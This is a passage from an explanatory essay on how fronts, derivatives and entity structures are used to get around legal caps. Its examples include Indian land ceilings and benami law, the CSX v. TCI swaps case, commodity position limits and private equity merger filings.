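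Vyas notes in *No Third Term* that a retired Harvard law professor recently argued that a president may have ways to serve a third term, though many constitutional scholars disagree.

Even if the plan is legal, neither partner could enforce it. A might refuse to resign after three years. If A does resign, B has no legal duty to nominate A as vice president, and Congress might reject the nomination. Amar suggests that A could avoid needing Congress's approval by staying president and temporarily handing presidential powers to B, as George W. Bush did when he was briefly anesthetized in 2002 and 2007. A could later take the powers back. But the Twenty-fifth Amendment would require A to declare that they are "unable" to do the job, which would be false if A were healthy. The partners' best security is that each needs the other at the next election, but this incentive to cooperate disappears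 before the last swap.

### How Indian landowners divided their holdings

Land ceilings gave Indian landowners a reason to use fronts on a much larger scale. Under a typical state law, landowners had to report all their land to the revenue office. The state then took any land above the limit, usually paid well below the market price for it, and gave it in small plots to landless workers and poor farmers.

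Indian landowners had plenty of warning that ceilings on landholdings were coming. National planners endorsed ceilings in the early 1950s, and in January 1959 the ruling Congress party called on the states to finish their land reform laws by the end of the year. Most states passed ceilings in 1960 and 1961. Many of these laws limited the holdings of each individual rather than each family, so an owner could legally keep more land by dividing it among relatives. Other owners transferred land on paper to servants, or to people who did not exist.

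Suppose a landowner has 100 acres of good irrigated land, and the law limits each family to 18 acres. It treats an adult son as a separate family, as many state laws did.

| Registered holder | Acres | Who controls the land |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner, spouse and young children | 18 | The landowner |
| Adult son | 18 | The son or the landowner |
| Cousin | 18 | The landowner |
| First servant | 18 | The landowner |
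| Second servant | 18 | The landowner |
| A person who does not exist | 10 | The landowner |

An honest return would show a surplus of 82 acres, or 64 if the son really owned his share. This one shows none.

The national guidelines of 1972 addressed part of the problem by directing states to treat a husband, wife and young children as one unit and to apply the new ceilings retroactively from January 1971. The earlier date helped against last-minute transfers, but not against those that landowners had made in the 1950s and 1960s.

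By the early 2000s, Indian states had declared about 7.3 million acres surplus, taken possession of about 6.5 million, and distributed about 5.4 million to about 5.6 million recipients, an average of just under an acre each. Lawsuits held up some of the remaining land, and some was unfit for farming.

The declared surplus was only about 2 percent of India's roughly 350 million acres of cropland. Fronts can't be the only reason it was so small, because states also exempted plantations and some other land, and families divided farms through ordinary inheritance. The official figures also don't measure how much land owners hid through fronts, since an owner who did this successfully had no surplus to declare.

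### Benami property and the courts

Indians call property held through a front *benami*, meaning roughly "without a name". One person pays for the property and registers it in another's name (Jaisingh, 2024, *Justice in Flux*). For more than a century, Indian courts generally treated the person who paid as the real owner, who could sue to recover the property if the front refused to hand it over.

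The Benami Transactions (Prohibition) Act of 1988 ended that protection. It barred a hidden owner from suing to recover property from a front, and made entering into a benami transaction a crime. It also allowed the government to take benami property, but the government never set up the procedure for doing so. The Act covered purchases that somebody else had paid for, so it might not apply when a landowner evaded a land ceiling by pretending to transfer existing land to a servant without payment. Officials had to challenge those transfers under the ceiling laws.

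In 2016 Parliament amended the Act to give officials a procedure for freezing and confiscating benami property, and set prison terms of one to seven years for people who took part in new benami transactions. The amended Act still allows a person to buy property in the name of a spouse or child with money from known sources.

In August 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not confiscate property that people had bought before the amendment. Chief Justice Ramana (2022) held in *Union of India v Ganpati Dealcom Pvt Ltd* that confiscation under the amended Act was a punishment, which the state could not impose for earlier transactions. The court also struck down the criminal and confiscation provisions of the original Act, which it described as "merely a shell", according to ThePrint's *'Substantive law, no retrospective application'*.

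The Supreme Court of India withdrew this 2022 judgment in October 2024, in *Union of India v Ganpati Dealcom Pvt Ltd*. The court said the judges should not have ruled on whether the 1988 provisions were constitutional, because nobody in the case had challenged them on that ground. It sent the appeal back for a new hearing and allowed parties to seek review of other cases that courts had decided based on the 2022 ruling.

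In 2025, another bench of the court refused the government's request to reopen one of those other cases, holding that a later change in the law is not a ground for review (Mittal, 2025, *SC's 2024 Order Allowing Union To Seek Review Of Benami Act Cases*). The bench expressly rejected the paragraph of the 2024 order that had invited such requests (TaxGuru, *Union of India & Ors. Vs Virendra Amrutbhai Patel*).

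In *Manjula v. D.A. Srinivas* (2026), two Supreme Court judges took the opposite view from the 2022 judgment on confiscation. The case concerned properties bought in 2006 and 2011. The judges held that the 2016 amendment applies to earlier purchases, because the 1988 Act had already prohibited benami transactions and the amendment only added a way to enforce the ban. They treated confiscation as a civil consequence, according to Bar and Bench's *Is your property now under the Benami Act's scrutiny?* (2026). This is the current position, but the appeal that the court restored in 2024 still appeared to be pending in mid-2026, and the bench that hears it could disagree.

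The 2026 case also shows how risky it has become to ask a court for help against a front or a front's heirs. The plaintiff claimed the properties under a dead man's will. According to SCC Online's *Supreme Court's Landmark Benami Act Ruling Explained*, the judges concluded that the plaintiff was really claiming to have paid for the properties, which the dead man had bought and held for the plaintiff's benefit. They ordered the government to confiscate the properties.

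### Why an office is easier to keep than a field

Kinship is the main tie that both presidents and landowners rely on to keep their fronts loyal. A wife or son often shares in whatever the patron keeps, so they have less to gain from betrayal. But legislators also think of relatives first when they write a ban, and a front's death can end the arrangement even if the front was loyal, as happened in Alabama.

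Secrecy matters far more for holding land through other people than for holding office that way. Voters in Alabama and Russia knew who stood behind the official candidate, and many approved. But a landowner's fronts work only while officials don't know about them, and neighbors usually know who takes the crop. In the late 1960s, leftist governments in West Bengal encouraged sharecroppers and farm unions to identify land hidden this way. The state has only about 4 percent of India's cropland, but it eventually accounted for about a fifth of all the land distributed in the country under laws capping landholdings.

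Under the 2016 amendment, a front who reports a patron may also face prison, which gives both a reason to keep the arrangement secret.

A landowner can usually use money and threats to keep control of land held in a servant's name. A servant who claims the field may lose a job, a house and a source of loans, and may have reason to fear violence. By contrast, a president who turns on a patron gains control of salaries, contracts, appointments and the police. Lourenço, whom dos Santos could have dismissed before the handover, dismissed dos Santos's daughter two months after it.

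The main difference between land and political office is that a patron can use land without holding legal title to it. A landowner can plant a field, harvest it and sell the crop while the deed carries a servant's name, and a disloyal servant has to go to court or force the patron off the land. A former president cannot sign a decree or dismiss a general, so the patron needs the successor's cooperation for every such decision and loses control if the successor stops taking orders.

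## Derivatives that give exposure without counted ownership

An Indian landowner could register a field in a servant's name and still take the crop. An investment fund can make a similar arrangement with a bank through a derivative, an ordinary commercial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The bank owns shares in a company, and the fund gains or loses money as the share price moves. A rule that counts only the shares a fund owns will miss this position. Commodity traders have also used derivatives to get around position limits.

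### How a cash-settled swap works

Suppose a company has 100 million shares priced at $50, and a fund wants the financial results of owning 10 percent of it. Buying 10 million shares would cost $500 million. Instead, the fund signs a one-year cash-settled swap with a bank, which means they settle in money and the fund never receives a share. The bank pays the fund any rise in the value of 10 million shares, plus the dividends on them. The fund pays the bank any fall in their value, plus 5 percent interest on $500 million.

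The bank would lose heavily on the swap if the share price rose, so it hedges by buying 10 million shares, whose gains would offset that loss. The table shows the results after a year in which the company pays a dividend of $1 a share.

| Millions of dollars | Price rises to $60 | Price falls to $42 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the value of 10 million shares | +100 | −80 |
| Dividends | +10 | +10 |
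| Interest the fund pays | −25 | −25 |
| Fund's result | +85 | −95 |
| Bank's result, shares and swap together | +25 | +25 |

The fund does exactly as well as if it had borrowed $500 million and bought the shares. The bank earns $25 million either way, and pays for its own borrowing out of that. The bank does not gain or lose from the company's performance, but it can cast 10 million votes.

The fund has no legal right to direct those votes, but it can choose its bank. In *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2008), a leading American case on these contracts, the court found that banks handled such votes differently. Citigroup's practice was not to vote hedge shares. Credit Suisse appeared to abstain if a client asked for its support in a contested election. Deutsche Bank did not forbid clients to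 influence its vote.

If the bank in the example abstains with its 10 million shares, the number of votes a side needs to win falls from just over 50 million to just over 45 million. This helps the fund if the shares' previous owners would have voted against the fund, but nobody can know how they would have voted.

The fund also has some influence over when a large block of shares comes onto the market, because the bank no longer needs its hedge once the swap ends and will normally sell the shares at once. The two sides can also agree to settle in shares, even if their contract calls for cash.

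### The duty to disclose at 5 percent

In the United States, anyone who becomes the "beneficial owner" of more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's shares must disclose it. The filing gives the owner's identity, the source of the money and any plans for control of the company. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. An investor who makes the disclosure may go well past 5 percent.

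Congress created the duty in the Williams Act of 1968, when buyers were increasingly taking over companies by offering to buy shares directly from the public. Shareholders had to decide whether to sell without knowing who was buying or why. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) that the disclosure also warns the company's managers, who can start defending their jobs.

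### CSX and The Children's Investment Fund

In 2006 The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, decided that the American railroad CSX was inefficient and could be worth more under different policies. It took out its first swaps in October and had exposure to 8.8 percent of CSX's shares by the end of the year and 14.1 percent by March 30, 2007. It began buying shares directly that spring but stopped at about 4.5 percent. Wachtell Lipton's *Decision in CSX on Derivatives and Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2008) values the shares under the swaps at more than $2.5 billion.

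TCI divided its swaps among eight banks, expecting each to buy CSX shares as a hedge. A bank whose holding passed 5 percent would have had to disclose it. Later in 2007, as TCI prepared to fight for seats on CSX's board, it moved swaps on 28.4 million shares to Deutsche Bank and on 18 million to Citigroup, leaving swaps on only 1,000 shares with each of the other six. TCI's manager, Christopher Hohn, conceded that he had chosen these two banks partly because he thought the choice would help in a vote. TCI and an allied fund, 3G Capital, filed their disclosure that December.

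CSX sued, and Judge Lewis Kaplan first considered whether TCI had the power to vote or sell the banks' shares. The banks had bought almost one share for each share in the swaps, within a day of each swap, and had sold them when the swaps ended. TCI knew they would, and Kaplan thought there were substantial reasons to call TCI a beneficial owner. But the evidence on voting was less clear, and he did not decide the question.

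Kaplan relied instead on an anti-avoidance rule. Under SEC Rule 13d-3(b), an investor counts as a beneficial owner if it uses a contract to avoid becoming one as part of a "plan or scheme to evade" disclosure. TCI's finance chief had told its board that one reason to use swaps was "the ability to purchase without disclosure to the market or the company". SEC staff had written to Kaplan that merely entering into a swap should not generally count as evasion. He answered that TCI had done more, because it used the swaps to hide the kind of accumulation that the law required investors to reveal.

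Kaplan ordered the funds not to break the disclosure law again, but held that precedent did not let him block them from voting their shares. The appeals court agreed on the second point, because shareholders had received the information roughly six months before the vote. The funds won four seats on CSX's board. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Second Circuit Issues Opinion in CSX v. TCI* (2011), from the firm that represented TCI, calls the campaign a success. Disclosing late therefore did little to stop the funds from gaining the influence they wanted.

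### What the appeal left open

The three appeal judges disagreed about swaps, so in 2011 they left that question unanswered. They asked the lower court to decide only whether TCI and 3G had formed a group to acquire the shares they owned outright, which together passed 5 percent in April 2007.

Judge Ralph Winter explained in a separate opinion why he would have ruled for the funds on the swaps question. He wrote that TCI could predict that the banks would buy shares but could not direct them to. A newspaper columnist whose tips reliably move investors does not own the shares they buy. Winter would have treated TCI as an owner only if it had an understanding with a bank about buying the hedge shares, voting them or selling them to TCI.

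He gave an example in which the interests of a bank and a fund diverged. The hedge fund Pershing Square had sold its Sears Canada shares for tax reasons and replaced them with swaps. Through a chain of further swaps, the shares went to the Bank of Nova Scotia, which later voted for a buyout that Pershing opposed.

Winter also wanted a rule that investors could apply without a trial about their motives. The Supreme Court had taken that approach to a related law on insiders' profits, which covers owners of more than 10 percent of a company. An investor with 13.2 percent sold down to 9.96 percent, then sold the rest. The Court let it keep the profit on the second sale even though it had planned both sales to avoid the law.

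TCI's conduct supports both judges' views. It moved its swaps to banks it thought would be helpful, which suggests that the choice of bank can help in a vote. But it also replaced some swaps with shares when a board fight looked likely, which would have been unnecessary if swaps had given it reliable control of the votes.

### Schaeffler and Porsche in 2008

In July 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned German maker of bearings, disclosed a position of about 36 percent in Continental, a much larger maker of tires and car parts. It owned 2.97 percent of the shares, just under Germany's 3 percent disclosure threshold. It had rights to obtain another 4.95 percent, just under a separate 5 percent threshold for such rights. Cash-settled swaps covered the remaining 28 percent or so, and German law did not count them toward either threshold.

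The German financial regulator, BaFin, found no breach of the disclosure rules. The swaps gave Schaeffler no right to the shares, and BaFin found no agreement with the banks about voting. Continental's managers opposed the bid but settled with Schaeffler in August after it raised its price.

Porsche held cash-settled options that paid out if Volkswagen's share price rose. It first disclosed the size of its position on Sunday, October 26, 2008.

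| Volkswagen's ordinary shares | Percent |
|---|---|
| Porsche's own shares | 42.6 |
| Covered by Porsche's cash-settled options | 31.5 |
| State of Lower Saxony | About 20.1 |
| Left for everyone else | About 5.8 |

The second row matters because the banks that had sold the options would normally have bought shares as a hedge. Lower Saxony did not intend to sell, so less than 6 percent of the shares remained in other hands, and index funds held some of those. But short sellers had borrowed and sold roughly 12 percent of the shares, expecting to buy them back at a lower price. They needed about twice as many shares as were available. The price rose from about €210 on Friday to a peak of more than €1,000 on Tuesday, briefly making Volkswagen the most valuable company in the world. Porsche then eased the shortage by closing out some of its options.

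Short sellers had misjudged how many shares were available because nobody had to disclose Porsche's options. The price other investors saw was also misleading. German prosecutors later charged two former Porsche executives with market manipulation, but a court acquitted them in 2016.

Britain began requiring disclosure of cash-settled positions in 2009, and Germany did so in 2012. A 2013 directive extended the duty across the European Union.

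### Archegos and the banks

Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, used swaps to make very large bets on a few media and technology companies, without trying to control their boards. A client usually deposits only part of a swap's value as security, so Archegos could take positions far larger than its own wealth. By March 2021 it had about $36 billion of its own money and $160 billion of exposure. Its position in the media company ViacomCBS equaled roughly half of the freely traded shares.

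Each bank could see its own contracts with Archegos but not those at the other banks. When ViacomCBS's price fell that month, Archegos could not provide the extra collateral the banks demanded. The banks sold the shares they held as hedges, which drove prices down further, and lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

Public disclosure at 5 percent would have shown the banks how large the positions were. The banks could also have protected themselves by demanding more collateral, and they did ask about Archegos's other holdings. Prosecutors said the firm lied in reply, and in 2024 a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation.

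### Shorter deadlines and guidance on swaps

An investor who passed 5 percent of a company's shares used to have ten days to disclose the stake and could keep buying in the meantime. Winter quotes a 1988 complaint by Senator William Proxmire that Carl Icahn had acquired 20 percent of the airline TWA before his ten days ran out. In October 2023, the SEC cut the period to five business days for investors who may seek influence over a company (SEC 2023).

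The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2022) had also proposed counting holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners. The SEC dropped that part and instead issued guidance on its existing rules. According to Pillsbury's *SEC Rule Changes Shareholder Ownership Reporting*, a holder can count as an owner if the derivative gives it power over voting or selling the shares, or if it acquired the derivative as part of a scheme to evade disclosure. A right to acquire the shares within 60 days can also make the holder an owner.

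The guidance concerned derivatives other than "security-based" swaps, a legal category that includes swaps on one company's shares. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*, it is consistent with the SEC's 2011 statement on security-based swaps. Under either statement, exposure alone does not make somebody an owner.

In December 2021, nine months after Archegos collapsed, the SEC separately proposed that investors report large security-based swap positions, which it would then make public (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*). It withdrew the proposal in June 2025 (Free Writings, 2025).

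Seward & Kissel's *SEC Issues New Section 13(g) and (d) and Schedule 14A Interpretations* describes newer staff interpretations on cash-settled swaps. Investors were still cautious about these contracts despite the SEC's earlier statements. Banks had also asked what the contracts meant for them, and SEC staff responded with a no-action letter, a statement that they will not recommend enforcement in the circumstances described.

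### The case for letting investors buy in secret

Finding a badly run company takes work, and an investor who finds one profits only by buying before others learn of the plan to improve it. Winter argued that swaps let funds profit from persuading managers to adopt better policies. If disclosure takes away too much of that profit, some funds may not look for badly run companies, and those companies' other shareholders will miss out on the improvement.

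In the earlier example, suppose better management would raise the share price from $50 to $60, and that research and a campaign would cost the fund $80 million. If the fund gets exposure to all 10 million shares at $50, it gains $100 million, so the campaign is worthwhile. If it must disclose after 5 million shares and the price jumps to $57, it gains $50 million on the first half and only $15 million on the second. It would lose $15 million after costs, so it doesn't run the campaign. If the price jumped only to $53, the fund would gain $85 million before costs and still go ahead.

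The fund's extra profit from secrecy comes from people who sold at $50 without knowing that a large buyer expected $60. The argument for secrecy is strongest when the campaign would not have happened without it, because the shareholders who kept their shares then gain as well. The argument doesn't apply to Archegos, which had no plan to improve the companies it bet on. It also supports secrecy only while a fund is building its position. By late 2007 TCI had finished most of its buying and was choosing banks with a vote in mind, which other shareholders had good reason to want to know.

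### Position limits on commodities

A commodity position limit is a hard ceiling, unlike the 5 percent line, which only triggers disclosure. The limit applies to a trader's total position across all accounts under common control.

The main contract is a future, an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of a commodity at a set price on a later date. One corn contract covers 5,000 bushels. Most traders close their contracts before delivery, but a trader who keeps enough contracts open can demand more corn than the sellers can find, then charge them heavily to cancel.

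This danger is greatest in the spot month, when delivery takes place. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) therefore sets its spot-month limits at no more than 25 percent of the deliverable supply. This is its estimate of how much of the commodity is of the right quality and can reach the delivery points. If sellers could deliver 40 million bushels of corn, the limit would be at most 10 million bushels, or 2,000 contracts.

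In other months, when no delivery is due, the concern is that very large bets will move prices sharply. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Futures and Swaps* (2011) traces this concern to studies of grain trading in the 1920s and 1930s, which found that large speculative positions could cause "wild and erratic" prices even when nobody meant to manipulate them. Congress authorized limits in 1936. For nine farm contracts with long-standing federal limits, the limit outside the spot month now depends on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. It is generally 10 percent of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5 percent of the rest. With 400,000 contracts outstanding, one trader could hold up to 13,750 (5,000 plus 8,750).

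Hedgers can go over the limits. A grain company with 15 million bushels in storage may sell 3,000 corn futures to protect itself against a fall in price. If the price rises instead, the company loses on the futures but its grain is worth more.

Speculators could once use the hedging exemption to get around the limits too. From 1991 the CFTC let some banks exceed the limits to hedge swaps they had sold to investors. An investor could buy a swap on as much corn as it liked, because the limits did not count the swap and exempted the futures the bank bought to match it. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021) ended these exemptions from January 2023. A bank can still get an exemption for a swap if its client is hedging and confirms this in writing, according to *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

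### Amaranth's move to another exchange

The hedge fund Amaranth bet heavily on natural gas prices in 2006, when the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) was the main regulated market for gas futures. At times Amaranth held around 40 percent of all NYMEX gas contracts for the coming winter. Except in a contract's last days of trading, NYMEX had no fixed limit on the size of a trader's gas position, only an "accountability level" above which it could question the trader and order cuts.

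In August 2006 NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its positions in gas contracts for the next two months. Amaranth did so, but it replaced them with swaps on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). The swaps paid out according to the NYMEX price, so they gave Amaranth nearly the same exposure. Federal law at the time exempted ICE's energy market from most regulation. A US Senate investigation found that Amaranth's overall position did not shrink. In September gas prices moved against Amaranth, and it lost about $6 billion and closed.

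NYMEX could count and cap only what traders held on its own exchange. In 2008, Congress gave the CFTC power over important contracts on markets like ICE's, but privately negotiated swaps remained outside federal limits.

### Which swaps count as equivalent

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended position limits to swaps that are "economically equivalent" to futures. In 2011 the CFTC issued a rule covering 28 commodities and argued that Congress had ordered limits whether or not the agency found them necessary. Exchanges and banks disagreed. In September 2012, two weeks before the limits were due to take effect, a federal court struck down most of the rule because the CFTC had wrongly treated the statute as clear on this point.

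The CFTC made three more proposals between 2013 and 2016 and completed none. Its 2021 rule covers 25 commodities and is based on a finding that limits on them are necessary. The limits on equivalent swaps took effect on January 1, 2023, more than 12 years after Congress asked for them.

Under the 2021 rule, a swap is equivalent only if its material terms are identical to those of a contract already under the limits. According to FIA, material terms include the commodity, the reference price, the end date and whether the swap settles in cash or by delivery. Contract size doesn't matter, so a trader can't avoid the limits by dividing one swap into smaller ones. But a swap that ends a week after the futures contract is not equivalent, even if their prices move almost identically.

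The industry and CFTC staff disagree about a very common kind of swap, which settles in cash but takes its price from a future that settles by delivery. FIA reports a widespread industry view that such a swap doesn't count toward the limits because the settlement types differ. Exchanges also list "look-alike" futures, which copy the price of the delivered contract but settle in cash, and the limits cover these too. In July 2022, the director of the CFTC's market oversight division said that a swap counts to the extent that it mirrors one of these look-alikes.

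Suppose the limit is 2,000 contracts, and a trader holds 2,000 look-alike futures and cash-settled swaps equal to another 3,000. On the industry's reading, only the futures count and the trader is within the limit, but on the staff's reading the swaps count too, which puts the trader 3,000 contracts over. In December 2022, FIA and ISDA, the trade association for swaps, asked the CFTC to settle the question. As of March 2026, the CFTC had not acted on their petition, and firms were choosing for themselves which reading to follow.

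### Counting by economic substance

One response to all these cases is to count toward the cap any contract that makes its holder gain or lose as an owner would. After the CSX ruling, Wachtell Lipton, a law firm known for defending companies against activist investors, argued for new disclosure rules on derivatives. In the meantime, it advised investors with exposure above 5 percent to disclose that exposure as if they owned the shares.

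Such a rule would have revealed TCI's position about a year before TCI did. It would also have covered the swaps and options of Schaeffler, Porsche and Archegos. The European rules suggest that counting cash-settled positions is workable. Kaplan made a similar point in 2008. By then, Britain required disclosure of economic stakes above 1 percent in companies involved in takeovers, and this had not harmed its markets.

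Deciding how much of each contract to count is harder. A swap on 10 million shares gains as much as the shares themselves, but an option on one share may gain only 40 cents when the share price rises by a dollar. European rules count such an option as 40 percent of a share. That percentage changes with the share price, and if it rises to 80 percent, the holder's counted position doubles and can cross a threshold without any trade.

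Exposure to a company is also different from power over it. Pershing had exposure to Sears Canada, but the Bank of Nova Scotia had the votes and used them against Pershing's wishes. A rule that counted exposure instead of votes would have missed the bank. A rule that counted both would include the same shares in two holders' totals. That is acceptable in a disclosure, but adding the totals would overstate how much of the company investors hold.

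In commodities, a broad definition of equivalence can even help a trader evade the limit, because traders may subtract the positions they have sold from equivalent ones they have bought. Suppose a trader has bought 5,000 futures and sold swaps equal to 4,000 contracts on a loosely similar product. If those swaps count as equivalent, the trader's net position is only 1,000, below a limit of 2,000. But the trader holds all 5,000 futures and could use them to squeeze the sellers. A narrow definition prevents that subtraction, but it also fails to count swaps that a trader adds to a futures position already at the limit.

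Kaplan's approach, which looks at why the investor chose the contract, avoids some of these calculations but requires evidence of motive. He had internal emails and a finance chief's remark to the board, but a more careful fund would leave less evidence. The case also took three years to reach a decision on appeal, and that decision left the main question open.

Counting too many holdings does less harm under a disclosure duty than under a position limit. With disclosure, an investor files an unnecessary form and perhaps pays more for the next shares it buys. An overly broad position limit may force a trader to sell contracts that posed no danger, and farmers and grain companies may find fewer people willing to take the other side of their hedges. Regulators can therefore use a broader test of economic substance for disclosure than for position limits.

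## Rules for treating separate entities as one actor

If the law counted every legal entity separately, a trader could get around a limit on commodity contracts by holding one full allowance in its own name and another through each company it owned. Setting up a company is cheap, so the limit would achieve little. Every cap therefore needs an attribution rule, which decides when the holdings of separate entities count as one actor's.

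Lawmakers use four main tests:

- Under an ownership test, B's holdings count as A's if A owns at least a set share of B.
- Under a direction test, they count if A has the power to decide what B does, whether or not A owns any of it.
- Under a test of acting together, they count if A and B cooperate toward a common aim, even if neither can give the other orders.
- Under a test of payment or benefit, they count if A paid for what B holds or takes the gains from it.

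The tests can give different answers. A pension fund may own most of a company but leave every decision to managers who own none of it. Two hedge funds may follow a shared plan to buy a company's shares without owning any part of each other.

### Ownership tests

Under US merger law, the "person" who must file is an ultimate parent entity, which the FTC defines as one that no other entity controls, together with everything it controls. An owner controls a corporation if it holds at least 50 percent of the voting shares or has a contractual power to appoint at least half the directors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. § 801.1 Definitions*, control of a partnership or other unincorporated business requires a right to at least 50 percent of its profits, or of its assets if it closes.

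To find the ultimate parent, lawyers start with the buyer and move up the chain of owners until they reach one that nobody controls. They don't multiply the percentages along the way. Suppose A is entitled to half the profits of each of two partnerships, and each partnership is entitled to a third of business E's profits. A will receive only a third of E's profits, but the rules credit A with the full two-thirds, so A controls E.

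The rules also add together the holdings of spouses and their minor children. But two companies controlled by the same foreign government count as separate, because a foreign state is not an "entity" under the rules.

US sanctions use the same percentage but combine the shares of different owners. Americans may not deal with people whom the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has blocked, or with companies in which blocked people together own 50 percent or more. Until August 2014, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014), OFAC checked only whether a single blocked person owned that much, so two blocked people could each own 49 percent of a company without the rule applying to it.

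In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to apply this approach to export controls. Its existing restrictions applied to foreign companies on its lists, so an unlisted subsidiary could often buy goods that its parent could not. The new "affiliates rule" extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies own 50 percent or more. The department suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce between the United States and China.

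Commodity regulators set a much lower threshold. Under the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), a trader must add to its own positions all those in any account whose trading it controls or in which it owns 10 percent or more. The CFTC wants to prevent anyone from building a very large position out of partial stakes in many accounts. But at 10 percent, the same contracts could count in full against as many as ten owners, rather than the two possible at 50 percent, even if those owners have never spoken to one another.

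The CFTC allows exemptions for this reason. A fund operator need not count client positions managed by an independent account controller, a trader who makes decisions without the operator's day-to-day direction. The CFTC first allowed this for commodity fund operators in 1988 and extended it to other kinds of firms in 1991 and 1999. A company that owns part of another can also file a notice showing that the two trade independently. Owners must still combine accounts that follow substantially identical trading strategies, so they can't copy one bet across several supposedly independent accounts.

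### Direction, cooperation and payment

Under European Union merger law, one company controls another if it can exercise "decisive influence" over it through shares, contracts or any other means, as Competition Policy International explains. The law sets no fixed percentage of shares, so an investor with 40 percent may qualify if the other shareholders are so scattered that it can expect to win every vote. US officials apply a similar test when they review foreign investments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* covers power "whether or not exercised", so officials don't have to prove that an investor has ever given an order.

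US share disclosure law also requires investors who act as a "group" in buying, holding or selling a company's shares to add their stakes together, so three funds with 2 percent each pass the 5 percent disclosure threshold as soon as they form a group. After that, any member's purchase counts as a purchase by the whole group, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*.

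It can be hard to tell a group from investors who merely talk to each other or reach the same conclusion. The SEC considered rewriting its rule on groups in 2023 but issued guidance instead, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2023). The guidance requires some evidence of concerted action or an informal agreement. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation complains that the SEC did not make clear what communication or conduct would be enough.

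The main example of a payment test is India's benami law, which looks at who paid for a property and who benefits from it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 800.104 Transactions or devices for avoidance* gives an American example, in which a foreign company sends money to a US citizen, who buys a US business on the company's behalf. The government can review the purchase as if the foreign company had made it. Payment alone would be a poor test, because a bank that lends someone the money for a house has paid for it without becoming its owner.

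Some rules combine several tests. A telecommunications rule, *§ 2.902* of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats a company as under another's control or direction if the other company owns 10 percent of it, can decide important matters for it, gives it orders or provides most of its funding.

### One ownership chart under seven rules

Suppose firm A owns 60 percent of a holding company, H, which owns 50 percent of an operating company, X. One unrelated investor owns the other half of X. A also has a one-third share in a partnership, P, and two unrelated partners have a third each. The table shows whether each rule would count the holdings of H, X and P as A's.

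| Rule | H | X | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger filings: 50 percent | Yes | Yes | No |
| US sanctions, if A is blocked: 50 percent, adding blocked owners together | Yes | Yes | Only if another partner is also blocked |
| US export affiliates rule (suspended), if A is listed: 50 percent, adding listed owners together | Yes | Yes | Only if another partner is also listed |
| US commodity limits: 10 percent | Yes, unless exempt | Yes, unless exempt | Yes, unless exempt |
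| EU mergers: decisive influence | Yes | Yes, jointly with the other investor | Only if A can block major decisions |
| US share disclosure: group | Only if A and H act together | Only if A and X act together | Only if A and P act together |
| Indian benami law | Only property that A paid for and benefits from | The same | The same |

A's economic interest in X is 30 percent (60 percent of 50 percent), slightly less than its one-third share of P. Yet the merger rules count all of X as A's and none of P. They also count X as part of the other investor's holdings, because that investor also has 50 percent of X.

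### How private equity purchases escape the merger test

A private equity firm uses money from investors such as pension funds to buy companies, which it manages until it sells them. In *Misaligned Measures of Control*, Asil, Barrios and Wollmann (2023) argue that US merger rules miss many of these purchases because the rules define control by ownership rather than management.

The firm usually buys a company through several investment vehicles, which are partnerships or corporations set up to hold investments. Taxable American investors prefer a partnership because it pays no income tax of its own. Universities and foreign investors often prefer a corporation, which pays the tax on business income so they don't have to file a return themselves. Large investors that have negotiated lower fees may use a separate vehicle that invests alongside the main fund. Asil and colleagues used industry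 data to construct a typical purchase.

| Investment vehicle | Share of the company it buys |
|---|---|
| Main partnership, for taxable American investors | 16% |
| Corporation for tax-exempt American investors | 45% |
| Corporation for foreign investors | 11% |
| Co-investment vehicle for large investors | 28% |

The private equity firm manages all four vehicles, so it runs the whole company. But no vehicle owns half the company, and normally no investor owns half of any vehicle. Each vehicle is therefore its own ultimate parent entity, which can remove the duty to file in several ways:

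- If the company is a partnership or limited liability company, a buyer has to file only if it gains control. The largest vehicle gets 45 percent, so nobody files, whatever the price.
- If the company is a corporation, each vehicle compares only its own part of the price with the filing threshold. In a $200 million purchase in January 2023, the largest part would have been $90 million, below the threshold of $101 million. At the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million, the full price could reach about $297 million.
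- A new vehicle often has no assets except the cash for its first purchase, which doesn't count toward the company-size test. In 2026 that test applies to purchases of up to $535.5 million, so four new vehicles with these shares could buy a corporation for nearly $1.2 billion without filing.

The firm could then buy a direct competitor the same way and run both companies without having reported either purchase to the antitrust agencies.

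Asil and colleagues compared how often private equity firms and publicly traded companies reported similarly priced purchases from 2003 to 2019. Merger filings are confidential, so they estimated filing rates from the names the FTC published when it ended a waiting period early. About 81 percent of filers requested this, and the FTC agreed to 77 percent of those requests. Almost no buyers filed for deals below the filing threshold. Above it, private equity buyers filed less often than public companies at every price, by more than 25 percentage points for deals between about $100 million and $500 million.

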